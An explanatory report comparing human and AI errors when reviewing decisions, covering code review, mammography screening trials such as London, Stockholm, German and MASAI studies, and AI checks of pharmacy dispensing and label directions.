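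This seems to support using both people and AI, but comments are a weak measure of errors. A reviewer who doesn't comment on a problem may have missed it or thought it too trivial to raise.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a firmer test, using 1,000 confirmed bugs from open-source projects, each traced to the change that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught some of these bugs before the change was merged, and the others were found only afterwards. In its five top-ranked comments, the best AI reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught in review and 64.2% of those found later.

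As with the head scans, the AI did worse on the bugs that human reviewers had missed, though it still identified nearly two-thirds of them. The comparison is imperfect because the missed bugs came from problem reports rather than review comments, and some may have been harder for any reviewer to spot from the code change alone.

The overlap almost disappears when reviewers have to make a judgement rather than find a bug. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied changes to the plain-language files that tell AI coding tools how to behave in a project. Even with access to the whole project, three AI reviewers recovered only 1.3% to 3.9% of the 1,962 concerns in a benchmark built from past reviews. People often asked whether a rule was complete or factually correct, whereas AI reviewers commented much more on surface structure. No compiler or test can show that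 a written rule is unnecessary or out of date. If an AI reviewer raises no concerns about such a file, that is very weak evidence that the file is sound.

### Why the errors overlap

Some cases are harder than others for both people and machines. Eckhardt and Lee gave this explanation for why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. It fits the head scans, where the second radiologist also shared far more misses with the first than chance would predict. It also fits the finding that AI reviewers did worse on large code changes and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code, both of which are probably hard for human reviewers too.

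A second cause is that the person and the AI rely on the same incomplete or mistaken record. In some of the failures that Yang and colleagues examined in their bug study, the AI had relied on a misleading code comment or description of the change, and so shared the author's misunderstanding. Health records can cause the same problem. In a Nigerian clinic study, covered under "Does AI review of diagnoses and prescriptions help patients?", the AI could not consider information that was missing from the record. A more capable model does not solve this problem unless it can get the missing information elsewhere, such as from a laboratory result or the patient.

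Training can also teach a system to miss what people miss. All three systems in the Stockholm study had learned from scans labelled by radiologists. If radiologists routinely overlook a certain kind of faint bleed, they will label scans containing it as healthy, and the system will learn to ignore it. Järlevi and colleagues did not measure how much of the overlap came from this. Labels based on biopsies or later scans would reduce the risk, since they don't depend on what a radiologist noticed the first time.

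People and AI can also make the same error because one was given the other's answer first. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 17 radiologists in Singapore to read 500 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it. The study's counts of disagreements between the radiologists and the AI match the readings made with AI. Together with the reported detection rates, these counts imply that radiologists using AI missed about 26% of the cancers the AI found and 74% of those it missed. Difficult images would produce some of this gap even if the radiologists had never seen the AI's output, so the figures do not show how much of it came from following the AI.

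*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers with and without AI help on 3,957 questions. Most of the tasks involve judging AI behaviour, such as whether a chatbot is lying or an AI's plan is unsafe, so the study applies to reviewing human decisions only by analogy. The researchers recruited 416 raters online and took the most common answer from three raters on each question.

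Without help, people answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and the AI model Claude Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so on these tasks a person was a more independent check on a model than another model was.

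People lost much of that independence when they saw the AI's suggestions. In one arrangement, raters saw Sonnet's three best answers in random order, each with a short reason. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. In a second arrangement, Gemini split each question into smaller parts and filled in most of the answers, and accuracy fell similarly, from 36.2% to 21.8%. People did better with help on the questions that the models got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed.

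The study did not randomly assign raters to the different arrangements, so differences between the groups may account for part of the fall. It also used questions chosen to be hard for both people and models, whereas a pharmacist or radiologist is usually right. Still, the result supports asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer. This keeps only their first decision independent of the AI, because a person who reconsiders after a flag has seen the AI's view.

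It is also hard to take advantage of the differences between human and AI errors. Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would have been right on 78% of the questions. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, most of them based on how confident each side was. On average, even the best rule for each combination of task and method scored 0.3 percentage points lower than the human or AI answers alone, whichever were better.

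### When the first decision also involved AI

Shared errors between models matter for AI review because people increasingly use AI to make the first decision. A programmer may write code with one model and have another review it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared dozens of models' answers on multiple-choice tests with three wrong options per question. Two models that were both wrong would pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they chose at random. The actual rate was substantially higher, and reached 97% for one pair of closely related models. Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same developer, had the same basic design, or were more accurate.

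Adding more models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For almost every question, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

The choice of model can make a large difference, however. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a difficult science question when at least one of them was wrong. The rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs. A team that writes code with one model therefore has good reason to review it with a model from another developer, and to test both models on its own past bugs to see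 whether they fail on different ones.

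## What happens when AI is the second reader of mammograms?

When an AI replaces one of two human readers, screening finds about as many cancers as before, and people do far less reading. Adding an AI to two human readers finds more cancers but also brings more healthy women back for tests. Under either arrangement, people still decide whether to act on what the AI marks. In the most detailed study, they dismissed about three-quarters of the AI's marks that could have led to an earlier cancer diagnosis, though many of those cancers may not have been recognisable at the time.

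### Computer-aided detection

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection, an older kind of software, for mammograms. The software marks suspicious areas, and the radiologist decides whether to investigate them. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the FDA requires radiologists to interpret the images before they see the marks, so the AI serves as a check on their first decision. Use grew quickly after Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payments in 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used the software on fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, and on 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008.

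Results in routine practice were poor. At seven US facilities that adopted the software between 1998 and 2002, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth, but the cancer detection rate stayed at about 4.2 per 1,000 mammograms. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found a smaller fall in specificity, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and no change in sensitivity.

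Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without. Specificity was almost the same (91.6% and 91.4%), and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, so inexperience with it does not explain them. Among 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup, but sensitivity may have been lower with the software because radiologists overlooked cancers it had left unmarked.

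The number of false marks helps explain why the software did so little good. The most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues considered was that it would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. In one study cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. Rejecting nearly all the marks was reasonable because so few were true, but it also made the rare true one easy to dismiss.

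An English randomised trial had a better result. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one reader with the software detected 198 of 227 cancers, and two readers without it detected 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%. But the trial did not test one reader without the software, so it cannot show how many of the 198 cancers a single reader would have found alone.

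### Replacing the second reader in London

Modern systems make far fewer false marks. The Google system that Warren and colleagues tested in London made 0.12 per healthy woman, compared with 1.59 per woman for older software in an earlier British study.

Warren and colleagues used the records of 50,000 women, most of them screened in 2016, so they already knew who had developed cancer over the following 39 months. For the same women, they compared the original decisions of both human readers with a version in which the AI's decision replaced the second reader's. Whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration, two readers from a panel of 22 looked at the case together and decided whether to recall the woman. The panel made 8,732 such decisions, none of which affected a patient's care.

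The AI could not process 8.7% of the cases, such as those of women with breast implants. After a few other exclusions, 45,602 women remained, of whom 723 had cancer.

| After arbitration | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity over 39 months | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Arbitrations at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements | 891 | 2,158 |
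| Arbitrations at the centre that arbitrates every recall | 2,558 | 3,125 |

The difference in sensitivity amounts to nine cancers, 356 compared with 347, and could be due to chance. The study's main aim was to check that the AI route was not worse by more than five percentage points, and the AI route met that standard for both sensitivity and specificity.

Replacing the second reader with AI halves the number of human readings for the women whose images the AI can process. The others still need two human readers, so the overall reduction is 46%. More arbitration offsets some of this reduction, with increases of 142% at the first centre and 22% at the second. The second centre already arbitrated every proposed recall, so many of the women the AI flagged would have gone to arbitration anyway.

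Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Their starting total appears to omit the arbitrations that already take place. Including them gives a saving of about a third at each centre.

### Why arbitration removed the early finds

The AI initially seemed able to find many cancers earlier than people could. In the table, a cancer is "flagged" if at least one of the two readers wanted to recall the woman, and "recalled" if the centre's arbitration upheld that decision. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

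| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: recalled | Human and AI: flagged | Human and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screenings (interval cancers) | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

Before arbitration, the route with AI flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, twice as many as the two human readers. After arbitration, it recalled only 8.8%, compared with 5.9% for the human route. For cancers found at the next screening, the AI route's share fell from 34.0% before arbitration to 8.1% after it.

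Arbitration also spared roughly 3,900 women an unnecessary recall. It cut the AI route's recall rate among women without cancer from about 12% to about 3%.

In 93 cases, the AI recalled a woman with cancer and the arbitrating pair overruled it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and the other 52 were found at the next screening.

The arbitrators seem to have been unable to tell the cancers the AI caught early from its false alarms. The AI had recalled about 105 of the 371 women whose cancer appeared later, and they overruled 80 of those recalls, or 76%. They overruled almost the same share, 74%, of its recalls of women without cancer, but only about 4% of its recalls of women whose cancer the original screening had found.

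One reason is that the AI often pointed to the wrong place. Warren and colleagues counted an AI recall as correct if the woman had cancer, wherever the AI had put its marks. Experts had recorded the cancer's position for 84 of the 93 women:

- In 36, the AI had not marked the cancer.
- In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer but also at least one other place.
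- Four had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one but missed another.

In the 36 women whose cancer the AI had not marked, an arbitrator who dismissed a harmless spot judged that spot correctly. Some of these recalls were probably due to chance. The AI recalled 7% of women without cancer, so it would have recalled about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers even if it could detect no early signs. It recalled four times as many, so it was detecting some real signs. But when Warren and colleagues counted only marks in the right place, the AI's sensitivity for later cancers fell from just under 30% to about 15%.

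Extra marks may also have distracted the arbitrators from the correct one. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 false marks each, more than ten times the rate for healthy women. The AI drew a box around each suspicious area but did not show a confidence level, so arbitrators could not tell a strong suspicion from one just above the threshold.

The arbitrators could also see women's earlier mammograms, which the AI could not use. Three-quarters of the 93 cases had earlier images, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated in the AI route. An area that has not changed in three years usually looks harmless, and Warren and colleagues suggest that this led some pairs to reject the AI's recall. That reasoning would be sensible, but it would sometimes miss a slow-growing cancer.

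Limited trust may have contributed. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. In a survey after the study, 15 of the 21 who replied said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve said it flagged too many calcium deposits, and twelve considered it unreliable when earlier images were available. These answers do not show whether distrust caused any particular rejection, and a reader who has seen many false alarms has good reason for some distrust.

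A cancer diagnosed two or three years later may have been impossible to recognise on the original images because it was tiny, hidden by dense tissue or not yet there. The experts who marked its position already knew where it had appeared. Even a recall might not have led to a diagnosis, because the follow-up tests could have come back clear. The 93 overruled recalls are therefore an upper limit on the number of diagnoses lost by rejecting the AI's advice. The 24 cases in which the AI marked only the cancer are the most likely to have been real missed opportunities.

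Arbitrators also made mistakes when no AI was involved. In the human route, they dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the original screening had found.

### Flags that only the AI raised

The London study used old images, but a Stockholm hospital had already tested AI on women as they came for screening. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes this study, called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists and an AI made by Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' results. If any of the three found something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. During the discussion, they could see the AI's score and an outline of the suspicious area.

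This design let the researchers work out how many cancers each combination of readers would have found. Reading by two radiologists led to 250 cancer diagnoses, by one radiologist and the AI to 261, by the AI alone to 246, and by all three to 269. The AI could therefore replace one radiologist without reducing the number of cancers found, or join as a third reader and lead to 19 more diagnoses than the two radiologists alone. The study did not follow up women whom all three readers had cleared, so it cannot show how many cancers all three missed. Lunit paid for part of the study. By December 2024, the hospital had replaced one of its two human readers with the AI in routine screening, according to ITN (2024).

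A German screening unit tested AI purely as an addition to its two radiologists, so its study is closer to AI review. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read each of 15,356 women's mammograms without seeing the output of Transpara, a commercial AI. Cases that either radiologist or the AI flagged went to a consensus conference, whose members could see the AI's results. The two radiologists alone would have found 105 cancers. The AI's flags led to another 10, an increase of 9.5%.

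Finding the extra cancers also meant discussing more cases at the conference, up from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalling more patients, up from 689 to 838. For each additional cancer found, there were 86 extra discussions and about 15 extra recalls.

Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a later analysis of the Stockholm data that can be used to compare these AI flags with flags from a single radiologist.

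| Who alone flagged the case | Cases flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, Stockholm | 1,858 | 263 | 9 |
| AI, Stockholm | 1,886 | 86 | 19 |
| AI, Germany | 861 | 149 | 10 |

In Stockholm, after discussing the mammograms, radiologists recalled 14% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone and 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. But among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist alone.

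Part of that gap may reflect stricter selection. If radiologists accept only the AI's most convincing flags, a larger share of the women they recall will have cancer. But that cannot explain why a similar number of AI flags led to twice as many cancers being found. The radiologists were probably too reluctant to act on the AI's flags, too willing to act on a colleague's, or both. It is unclear how many cancers they missed by rejecting AI flags, because the 1,800 women affected had no further tests at the time.

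The radiologists may have trusted a colleague more than a machine. The researchers also suggest that the AI picked up fainter signs, which would make its flags harder to confirm by eye. The two explanations call for different remedies, and the Stockholm data are not enough to distinguish between them.

The German conference was more willing to act, recalling 17% of the women flagged only by the AI, but just 7% of those women had cancer. The comparison shows that arbitrators can treat AI flags very differently, even when both groups can see the AI's scores. It does not show which service had the better policy, because the two used different AI systems and screened different populations.

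Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. All nine invasive cancers that only the German AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI also missed 13 cancers that a radiologist had found, including four "triple-negative" tumours, an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues estimate that one radiologist and the AI together would have found all 10 of the AI's extra cancers but missed four or five others. They would still have found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did, but the mix would have been different and possibly included fewer dangerous cancers, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

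The German study's follow-up was too short to show whether the extra detections prevented later cancers. An earlier study, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023), also added AI after two human readers. There, a single radiologist reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged, and detection rose by 7%, according to Lehnen and colleagues. Extra cancers can therefore be found without a full conference, but no one compared a single radiologist with a conference on the same flagged cases.

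### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on later cancers comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial that combined triage with AI marks for radiologists. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard double reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read images that the AI scored 1 to 9 for risk, and two read those it scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Because the AI influenced the reading from the start, MASAI did not test AI as a reviewer of decisions radiologists had already made.

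*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Earlier reports from the same trial, summarised in ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, found 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected at screening with AI support.

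The trial provides good evidence that a screening service can save this much work without a large rise in interval cancers, but much weaker evidence that AI prevents them. The widely reported 12% reduction is a difference of about 11 cancers, and the margin of error runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

The published rates also imply that screening detected roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, far more than the drop in interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still have helped some women, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Every cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, whether or not finding it helped the patient. There is some sign that the AI helped with dangerous cancers, as the AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared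 with 48) and fewer of the faster-growing types (43 compared with 59).

MASAI's sensitivities are not comparable with the London ones, which also count cancers found at the next screening.

A much larger British trial, EDITH, will test whether AI can replace one of the two people who read each mammogram, the arrangement studied in London. It began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). The trial has no results yet.

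### Who should settle a disagreement, and with what information

None of these studies gave the same disputed cases to different kinds of arbitrator, so there is no direct evidence on whether one radiologist, a pair or a larger conference decides best. The London data suggest that a service need not use scarce expert time to arbitrate recalls on which the human and the AI agree. In the AI route, the centre that arbitrated only disagreements did at least as well as the centre that arbitrated all recalls, with about a third fewer arbitrations, though the two centres also had different patients and readers.

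Arbitrators should probably look at the images before they see the AI's marks, as the London pairs did, but they may still treat the AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. A service could test for this bias by presenting some flags without revealing whether a person or the AI had raised them. If arbitrators then recalled more of the women flagged by the AI and found more cancers, distrust of the AI would be a likely reason they had missed cancers before. If nothing changed, the signs of cancer were probably too faint for them to recognise.

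Warren and colleagues recommend showing arbitrators the type of abnormality the AI flagged and its confidence score for each mark. Knowing the type could help with calcium deposits, which two AI systems handled poorly. In the German study, none of the flags that Transpara raised for calcium deposits alone with a score below 75 led to a cancer diagnosis, so a service could drop such flags to reduce the conference's workload. Confidence scores are less promising on their own, since the Stockholm radiologists already had them and still recalled fewer than one in 20 of the women flagged only by the AI.

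An AI's score is of little use to an arbitrator who does not know how often similar scores have turned out to be cancer. A more useful figure would be, for example, that at least 1% of the cases flagged only by the AI in Stockholm led to a cancer diagnosis, about twice the rate for cases flagged by only one radiologist. To provide such figures, a screening service has to track every flagged woman, including those it does not recall. It could also show arbitrators the rejected cases that later proved to be cancer, so that they learn which faint signs flagged by the AI to take seriously.

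Rereading a mammogram cannot reveal a cancer that it does not show clearly, so in such cases a different kind of scan may help more than another opinion. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial involving women whose mammograms were negative but whom an AI judged to be at high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not.

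MRI is much more sensitive than mammography, so some of that benefit would probably appear however a service chose the women. It is also too expensive to use for every AI flag. Warren and colleagues mention two other ways to avoid relying only on what arbitrators can see. A service could recall women directly when the AI's confidence is very high, and it could invite others back sooner than usual. Both would act on AI flags without requiring a person to see what the AI detected, so the service would first need to know how often flags at that level of confidence are correct among its own patients.

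## Can AI catch errors in the pharmacy?

AI can find many of the errors that pharmacists and technicians overlook. It does best at recognising pills and comparing written directions, and less well at judging whether an order is safe for a particular patient. But the main studies measured mock decisions or errors caught inside the pharmacy, so it is still unclear whether fewer patients receive the wrong medicine when pharmacies use AI.

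### How good is the human check?

Before a medicine leaves the pharmacy, staff have to check that the right pill is in the bottle, that the directions on the label match what the doctor wrote, and that the order is safe for the patient. In each of these checks, the pharmacist is already reviewing someone else's work.

There is only weak evidence that a second human check reduces medication errors, partly because pharmacy records count only the errors that checkers notice. Ouda, Chaabi and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Reducing Dispensing Errors for Patient Safety*, call double-checking essential but note that fatigue, workload and inconsistent procedures limit it. Some US states let a second technician make the final check instead of a pharmacist, but *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*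 notes that this does not remove the risk of human error.

Experiments with planted errors give a more direct measure. In one, pharmacists working without AI stopped 81% of wrongly filled bottles. In another, pharmacists without AI found 46% of the problems hidden in complicated hospital cases. In both, the pharmacists missed many errors that AI might catch, and both experiments also tested them with AI.

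### Is the right pill in the bottle?

Researchers at the University of Michigan trained image-recognition software on about 433,000 photographs from a mail-order pharmacy, where a robot photographs each open bottle after filling it. The software predicts which product the pills are and compares the prediction with the prescription. It makes 50 predictions for each photograph, each with a different random set of its internal connections switched off. The researchers use the agreement among these predictions as a measure of the software's confidence.

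*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised crossover trial of this software with 30 US pharmacists. Each pharmacist judged 100 mock fills with AI and 100 without, in random order. Half the pharmacists saw advice on whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a chart of the 50 predictions. The pharmacists saw the advice while they were deciding, so the trial tested AI as an adviser rather than as a reviewer of decisions already made.

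In each set of 100 fills, 24 bottles held the wrong drug. As in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, difficult photographs lowered the software's accuracy at identifying pills to 79%. Its advice was right more often, in 82 of 100 trials, because it misidentified the pills in three wrongly filled bottles but still advised rejecting those bottles.

| Correct decisions by pharmacists | No AI | Plain advice | Advice showing uncertainty |
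|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rightly objects | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI wrongly approves | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI rightly approves | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI wrongly objects | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All decisions | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

(The "No AI" column repeats one figure for all wrong drugs and one for all right drugs.)

When the AI correctly objected to a wrong drug, pharmacists let through 8% of these bottles if it gave plain advice and 4% if it showed the uncertainty chart, compared with 19% when they worked alone. Wrong objections led pharmacists to reject more correct fills. They rejected 19% of the correct fills that the AI wrongly challenged with plain advice, compared with 5% when they worked alone. Rejecting a correct fill leads to a recheck or a refill, which is far less serious than giving a patient the wrong drug.

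The trial provides the least evidence about the most dangerous situation, when the AI wrongly approves a bottle. This happened only twice per pharmacist, giving 30 decisions in each group, so the 76.7% and 83.3% in the table are 23 and 25 correct decisions. That difference of two decisions is the basis for Lester and colleagues' conclusion that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists against bad advice. Pharmacists would have got about 24 right at the rate they achieved without AI, so the trial also can't show whether a wrong approval makes them less careful.

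Some of the improvement over working without AI may come from easier images, because the pharmacists saw different photographs in the two halves of the trial. The two advice groups saw the same photographs, but each had only 15 people, and those who saw plain advice were older, with an average age of 43 compared with 36.

Overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between plain advice and the uncertainty chart. Pharmacists who saw plain advice were the most accurate overall, but those who saw the chart stopped more of the wrong drugs. The chart group seem to have become more cautious in general, as they also rejected more correct fills that the AI had approved.

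A rough calculation shows what this could mean at more realistic rates. Suppose 10,000 bottles reach the pharmacist, 100 of them hold the wrong drug, and the AI's advice is right for 98.5% of both the correct and the incorrect bottles. If pharmacists responded to the advice exactly as they did in the trial, the results would be:

| | Wrong drugs released (of 100) | Correct fills rejected (of 9,900) |
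|---|---|---|
| No AI | 19 | 535 |
| Plain advice | 8 | 106 |
| Advice showing uncertainty | 4 | 596 |

Plain advice would improve both figures. The uncertainty chart would stop about four more wrong drugs than plain advice, but it would also lead to about 490 more rejections of correct fills. A pharmacy might accept that for drugs where a mix-up could kill, but probably not for every drug.

Real pharmacists would probably behave differently, though. In the trial, about one bottle in four held the wrong drug, and people who expect errors that often are likely to look harder and reject bottles more readily than people who seldom see an error. Real pharmacists might also defer more to an AI that is almost never wrong.

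### What pharmacists looked at

A webcam tracked the pharmacists' eyes during the trial. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* reports that between 19% and 26% of their fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) were on the AI's panels. They still looked at the photograph of the filled bottle about as often with plain AI advice (an average of 4.3 fixations per bottle) as without AI (4.4). With the uncertainty chart, the average rose to 5.1.

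The pharmacists spent a median of 0.80 seconds looking at the filled bottle both with plain AI advice and with no AI. This is mildly reassuring, because they would have looked for less time if they had simply handed the job to the AI. The paper suggests that people who saw plain advice may have relied on it too much, since they spent less time on the bottle than people who saw the uncertainty chart. But that difference seems to exist because the chart added time, not because plain advice reduced it.

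When the AI's advice was wrong, pharmacists looked at the filled bottle for a median of 1.30 seconds, compared with 0.81 when it was right. They may have noticed a problem and checked more carefully. Or the pills that the software gets wrong may also be hard for people to tell apart, and would have taken longer to check anyway.

The AI did not clearly save time. Lester and colleagues report that plain advice made pharmacists no faster in any of the four situations. The group that saw the uncertainty chart was 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster per bottle than the plain-advice group, but its members were also younger. The researchers registered the trial only after running it, and the journal's editor warns that late registration does not prevent researchers from changing their outcome measures.

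### Flags after the pharmacist's decision

In the Michigan team's second trial, described under "What is AI review of a human decision?", a message appeared only if the AI disagreed with the pharmacist's answer. The registry entry, University of Michigan's *Preventing Medication Dispensing Errors in Pharmacy Practice With Interpretable Machine Intelligence*, lists faster work, higher accuracy and more trust as the hoped-for effects. The paper by Kim and colleagues covers only trust and does not report how often pharmacists changed their answers after a flag, the figure that would show whether the review reduced errors.

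In 95 of the 194 true flags reported in the paper, the pharmacist had accepted a wrong drug, and in the other 99 the pharmacist had rejected a correct fill. So only about half of the errors that the AI caught could have harmed a patient.

The false flags also went in both directions. In 769 cases, the AI challenged a pharmacist who had rightly accepted a correct fill. In the other 68, it challenged a pharmacist who had rightly rejected a wrong drug, and a pharmacist who gave way would have released it. (The paper's table appears to swap the labels of these two groups. The trial plan gave each of the 50 pharmacists 16 correct fills that the AI would get wrong, or 800 in all, and the table has 798 such cases under the label for wrong fills.)

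A pharmacy could avoid the dangerous flags by showing a message only when the pharmacist is about to release a drug. It would miss the chance to correct some needless rejections, but the AI could never lead a pharmacist to release a wrong drug they were going to stop. This holds even for a more accurate AI, because releasing a wrong drug is so much more harmful than rejecting a right one.

Pharmacists missed wrong drugs more often when the AI missed them too. Before seeing any message, they accepted 22 of the 90 wrong drugs that the AI judged to be correct (24%), compared with 95 of the 1,045 that it recognised as wrong (9%). This resembles the pattern in the head scans that Järlevi and colleagues studied. It also has a plausible cause, since 93% of the AI's mistakes were between pills of the same colour and shape. However, each pharmacist saw only about two bottles with a wrong drug that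 the AI had missed, so a few unusually difficult photographs could account for the gap. Pharmacists wrongly rejected between 3% and 4% of correct fills whether or not the AI was right, so there was no sign of shared errors on those.

Pharmacists lost trust in the AI more easily than they gained it. They rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each bottle. Trust rose by less than 3 points on average after the AI caught a wrong drug, and fell by 9 after it wrongly challenged a correct fill. When the AI challenged someone who had rightly rejected a wrong drug, trust fell by 18. These changes depended on the pharmacists finding out at once who had been right. In a working pharmacy, nobody tells them, and they may never learn of a wrong drug unless a patient brings it back.

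### Do the directions match the prescription?

A doctor's instructions are often full of abbreviations, and a technician retypes them in plain language for the label. A small mistake can be fatal, such as writing "once daily" on the label for a patient who should take methotrexate once a week.

*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that Amazon Pharmacy tested in its own operations. MEDIC suggests wording for the label before the technician types anything. It reviews the technician's work only afterward, by comparing the typed or edited directions with the doctor's original and flagging any difference in meaning.

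MEDIC first applies rules that expand abbreviations and tidy up the text. A small language model then picks out the parts of each instruction: the verb ("take"), the dose, the route into the body, the frequency and any extra details. MEDIC does this for both versions and compares them part by part, so it can ignore differences in wording and still catch a change from "weekly" to "daily".

MEDIC flagged 95.1% of the past mistakes that Pais and colleagues tested it on, but pharmacists had already caught all of those mistakes and sent them back for correction. The AI systems that read head scans did much worse on the bleeds that radiologists had missed, and MEDIC may likewise do worse on the errors that get past pharmacists. The test also could not measure false flags, because every case contained an error. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that the flags performed differently in live use, which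 they attribute to unpredictable human behaviour, limits of the system and poor data.

In live use, MEDIC reduced "near-misses" involving directions by 33% (margin of error 26% to 40%) compared with Amazon's previous software, not with technicians working unaided. A near-miss is an error that the pharmacist catches and sends back before the medicine reaches the patient. This was a before-and-after study, so other changes in the pharmacy may have contributed. The study also measured MEDIC as a whole, so it doesn't separate the effect of the flags from that of the suggested wording.

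Near-misses are also an ambiguous measure of safety. In Stanford University's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk*, Mohsen Bayati, one of MEDIC's developers, describes them as a stand-in for errors. But the number of near-misses depends on how many errors technicians make and what share of them pharmacists catch. Suppose technicians make 100 errors and pharmacists catch 90, so 10 reach patients. If near-misses then fall to 60, technicians may be making only 67 errors, with pharmacists still catching about 90% and 7 reaching patients. Or technicians may still be making 100 errors, while pharmacists who have come to rely on the software catch only 60, so 40 reach patients.

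The first explanation is more likely, because a comparison of suggested wordings had already shown that MEDIC was fairly accurate. Technicians also adopted more suggestions than with the old software and edited the adopted ones 44% less often. Better suggestions would explain both changes, but so would less careful reading. To settle the question, Amazon would need to re-check a random sample of the labels that pharmacists approved.

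Much of MEDIC's safety comes from rules that block a suggestion when, for example, the verb is "apply" but the drug is a tablet, or the frequency is missing. These rules block suggestions in roughly a fifth of cases. On 1,200 prescriptions, another model, trained on 1.5 million examples, would have caused about 1.5 times as many near-misses as MEDIC overall. But on the cases where MEDIC made a suggestion, the other model would have caused only 0.58 times as many as MEDIC. It did worse overall because it also answered the difficult cases, with misleadingly high confidence.

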